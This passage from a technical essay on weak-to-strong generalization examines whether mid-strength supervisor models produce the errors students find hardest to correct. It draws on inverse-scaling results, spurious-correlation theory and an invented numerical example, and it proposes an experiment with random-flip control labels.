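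A larger model also isn't always a stronger supervisor on these tasks. A medium-sized model that scores below chance on NeQA is less accurate than a small model that guesses, so it isn't a mid-strength supervisor. The hypothesis requires mixed datasets like the invented one, where overall accuracy improves while accuracy on some questions gets worse.

### What newer models do

Researchers have rarely used recent systems to repeat the contest's comparison of model sizes. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied how long models reasoned before answering. On the contest's tasks, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini mostly stayed the same or improved as they reasoned longer.

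Distractors still affected these models on tasks the researchers designed themselves. With longer reasoning, irrelevant information increasingly distracted Claude models, while OpenAI's o-series models resisted it better but relied too much on familiar ways of framing a problem. These results concern reasoning length, so they don't show whether a medium-sized model would do worse than a small one.

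*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compares models of different sizes and reports that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 7.7 percent of the problems in standard benchmarks. The paper attributes this to prompts that lead large models to overthink, rather than to a lack of ability. The problem affects the largest models, so the result doesn't support a dip among mid-sized models.

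A weak-to-strong experiment could look for such a dip in the supervisors. Researchers would finetune models of several sizes on correct labels and count the test examples that small and large models reliably get right but medium-sized ones get wrong. They would need to retrain each size several times, because a small model that guesses on a two-class task will get about half the examples right by luck.

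### Overfitting and the size of the gap

If the errors of mid-strength supervisors were the easiest to copy, students might overfit most to those supervisors. A student overfits when its predictions keep getting closer to the weak labels while its true accuracy falls. Burns and colleagues saw this when the gap between supervisor and student was large, but typically not when it was small.

Choosing the stopping point with correct labels shows how large the damage was. In reward modeling, this raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. On the language tasks, when the gap between supervisor and student was large, it beat stopping based on the weak labels by about 15 points with naive finetuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

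The results don't settle whether overfitting peaks with mid-strength supervisors, though the simplest reading is that it keeps getting worse as the supervisor gets weaker. The researchers defined the gap by training compute and combined students of different sizes. A supervisor far smaller than its student may still perform well above chance, so some of the large gaps could involve mid-strength supervisors. Comparing large gaps with small ones also can't show whether there is a peak between them.

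### How often students repeat their supervisors' mistakes

A more direct measure is how often the student agrees with its supervisor on examples that the supervisor gets wrong. In a two-class task, agreeing on these examples means making the same mistake. Write $a$ for the student's agreement with the supervisor where the supervisor is wrong and $b$ for their agreement where it is right. The student's error rate is

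$$
e\,a + (1-e)(1-b).
$$

The first term counts repeated mistakes and the second counts new ones. Of the two claims about mid-strength supervisors, the first is about $a$ and the second is about $e \times a$.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeat fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. Weakening the supervisor also widens the gap in strength between the two. If it has the same effect as enlarging the student, a given student would repeat a larger share of the mistakes of a supervisor close to its own strength than of a mid-strength one. That would contradict the claim that mid-strength supervisors make the errors hardest to correct.

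The second claim would require students to repeat a much larger share of a mid-strength supervisor's mistakes than of a weaker one's. Suppose a student repeats half the mistakes of a supervisor with a 48 percent error rate, which adds 24 points to the student's own error rate. With a supervisor whose error rate is 30 percent, the student would have to repeat more than 80 percent of the mistakes to add more than 24 points.

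But agreement alone overstates copying. Near-peer supervisors make many of their mistakes on questions so hard that the ceiling model, the same student trained on correct labels, would also get them wrong. Subtracting the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the ceiling model also makes from the agreement rate gives a better estimate of how much the weak labels caused. In this invented example, the ceiling is 90 percent.

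| Supervisor | Error rate | Supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats | Supervisor's mistakes that the ceiling model also makes | Difference | Repeated mistakes due to the weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-chance | 48% | 50% | 12% | 38% | 18.2 points |
| Mid-strength | 30% | 65% | 25% | 40% | 12.0 points |
| Near-peer | 10% | 80% | 60% | 20% | 2.0 points |

The first claim is narrowly true here, and the second is false. The near-chance figure is also ambiguous, because a student that learned nothing and guessed would repeat half of its supervisor's mistakes. Raw agreement would make the near-peer supervisor's errors look the hardest to correct, even though most of those errors have little to do with supervision.

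### Spurious correlations

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse systematic errors caused by spurious correlations, which are patterns that usually accompany the right answer but don't determine it. In their example, a model has to tell cows from camels. Most pictures show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, but a minority have an unusual background.

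The supervisor trains on labelled data in which a fraction $\eta_\ell$ of examples belong to the minority. The student trains on weak labels for other data, in which the fraction is $\eta_u$. Both are linear models on fixed features. In the simplest case, the test set is half minority examples, the student has plenty of weak labels, and the two models represent the background in unrelated ways. Their errors are then proportional to

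$$
\text{supervisor: } p + M\left(\tfrac12-\eta_\ell\right)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + M(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2.
$$

Here $p$ measures how complicated the supervisor's representation of the background is, and $M$ measures how clearly that representation separates the two groups. The student avoids most of the error from $p$ because its features differ from the supervisor's. But it also has an error that depends on the difference between its data and the supervisor's.

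The table applies the formulas with invented values of $p = 5$ and $M = 100$.

| Minority share in supervisor's data | Supervisor's error | Student's error, 10% minority in its data | Student's error, 30% minority | Student's error, 50% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| 30% | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 17 | 5 | 1 |

The supervisor improves as its training data become more balanced, but the student may improve or get worse. If 10 percent of the student's data are minority examples, the most accurate supervisor produces the worst student. The student's error depends on the squared difference between the minority shares in the supervisor's and student's data, so in each column the error can be smallest in the middle of the range but is largest at one end.

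If the supervisor becomes stronger by training on more labelled examples instead, its error and the student's shrink by the same factor. The student therefore keeps a constant proportion of its supervisor's error, again with no peak in the middle. In this theory, both models could solve the task perfectly with unlimited correct labels, so the theory doesn't cover supervisors that are too weak to represent the task.

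Liu and colleagues also ran experiments on four image datasets with spurious correlations, such as water birds that usually appear against water. They paired supervisors and students from five pretrained image networks and trained only the final classification layer. The results fit the theory. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, the student's gain increased as its own data became more balanced. When the supervisor had learned from imbalanced data, the gain was positive if the student's data had the same imbalance, but shrank as that data became more balanced.

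Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss less sensitive to wrong labels, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. These experiments varied the balance of the data and the pair of models, but they did not vary supervisor accuracy across the range from near chance to near the ceiling. They are therefore better evidence that the student's data affect how much it copies the supervisor than evidence about mid-strength supervisors.

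### What other theories imply for the middle of the range

Other theoretical work gives no general reason to expect a peak. In the linear model Wu and colleagues analyse, the copying rate depends on where the supervisor's errors lie, not directly on its accuracy. A supervisor that improved mainly by reducing errors the student filters out anyway would barely benefit the student.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study two-layer networks with random features and find a setting in which the student's error is proportional to the square of its supervisor's error. Halving the supervisor's error cuts the student's to a quarter, so the student removes a larger proportion of the error as the supervisor improves. In this setting, the supervisor's errors are easiest to correct when the supervisor is near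 the top of the strength range. The result requires a simple target function and a suitable stopping time. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

The range that Li and Cai prove for a linear student's error doesn't settle whether mid-strength supervisors make the errors hardest to correct. If the student's error with correct labels is 2, a supervisor with a squared error of 48 can produce a student with an error anywhere from 2 to 50. For supervisors with errors of 30 and 10, the ranges are 2 to 32 and 2 to 12. The student's error could therefore be highest with the middle supervisor, fall steadily as the supervisor improves, or even be highest with the best supervisor. Only the upper limit of the range necessarily falls as the supervisor improves.

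### An experiment that could settle the question

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether mid-strength supervisors make the errors hardest to correct. The closest is a SciQ comparison by Burns and colleagues, which trained some students on labels from restricted classifiers and others on equally accurate labels with random flips. At each accuracy, the gap between the two students is the accuracy lost because the errors are patterned. Students trained on the classifiers' labels barely improved on the classifiers, so if students trained on random flips got close to their ceiling at every accuracy, this loss was largest for the weakest supervisors. But the students had all their supervisors' features, which made copying unusually easy.

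A better test would finetune one language model on labels from about ten supervisors, with accuracies from just above chance to just below the student's ceiling. Each supervisor would have a control set, made by taking the correct labels for the same examples and randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisor's error rate in each class. Training would use the ordinary loss and only hard labels, because random flips have no natural confidence levels.

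The difference in accuracy between the control student and the student trained on real weak labels would isolate the accuracy lost to error structure. If random errors averaged out completely, the simple model predicts losses of 3.8, 14.4 and 7.2 points for near-chance, mid-strength and near-peer supervisors when the systematic share of errors rises with supervisor strength, and 19.2, 12 and 4 points when that share is constant.

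Too few labels could create a false peak at mid-strength supervisors. With a supervisor at 52 percent accuracy, both students might learn almost nothing and score about the same, whatever kind of errors the supervisor made. The difference between their scores would also be small for a near-peer supervisor, which makes few errors. It would then be largest in the middle even if the systematic share of errors never changed. Repeating the experiment with ten times as many labels would help to rule this out. A false peak should move towards supervisors with near-chance accuracy as the control students learn from noisier labels, while a real one should stay in the middle.

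Researchers could use the same training runs to test whether a student is more likely to copy any given error from a mid-strength supervisor than from a weaker or stronger one. For each supervisor, they would measure the share of its mistakes on new examples that the student repeats, then subtract the share that the control student also gets wrong. The control student learned from equally inaccurate labels but never saw the supervisor's pattern of errors, so the subtraction accounts for mistakes caused by difficult questions or poor learning.

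The experiment would need 120 student training runs to cover ten supervisors, two kinds of labels, two training-set sizes and three random seeds. With a test set of 10,000 examples, an accuracy near 80 percent would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with supervisors that are weak for different reasons.

Including a dataset with a known distractor, such as a mixture of ordinary and negated questions, would help. If medium-sized supervisors follow the distractor after finetuning and their students copy them, the experiment should find a peak on that dataset. If it does, the absence of a peak on other datasets would be more convincing, because the method would have been shown to detect one.
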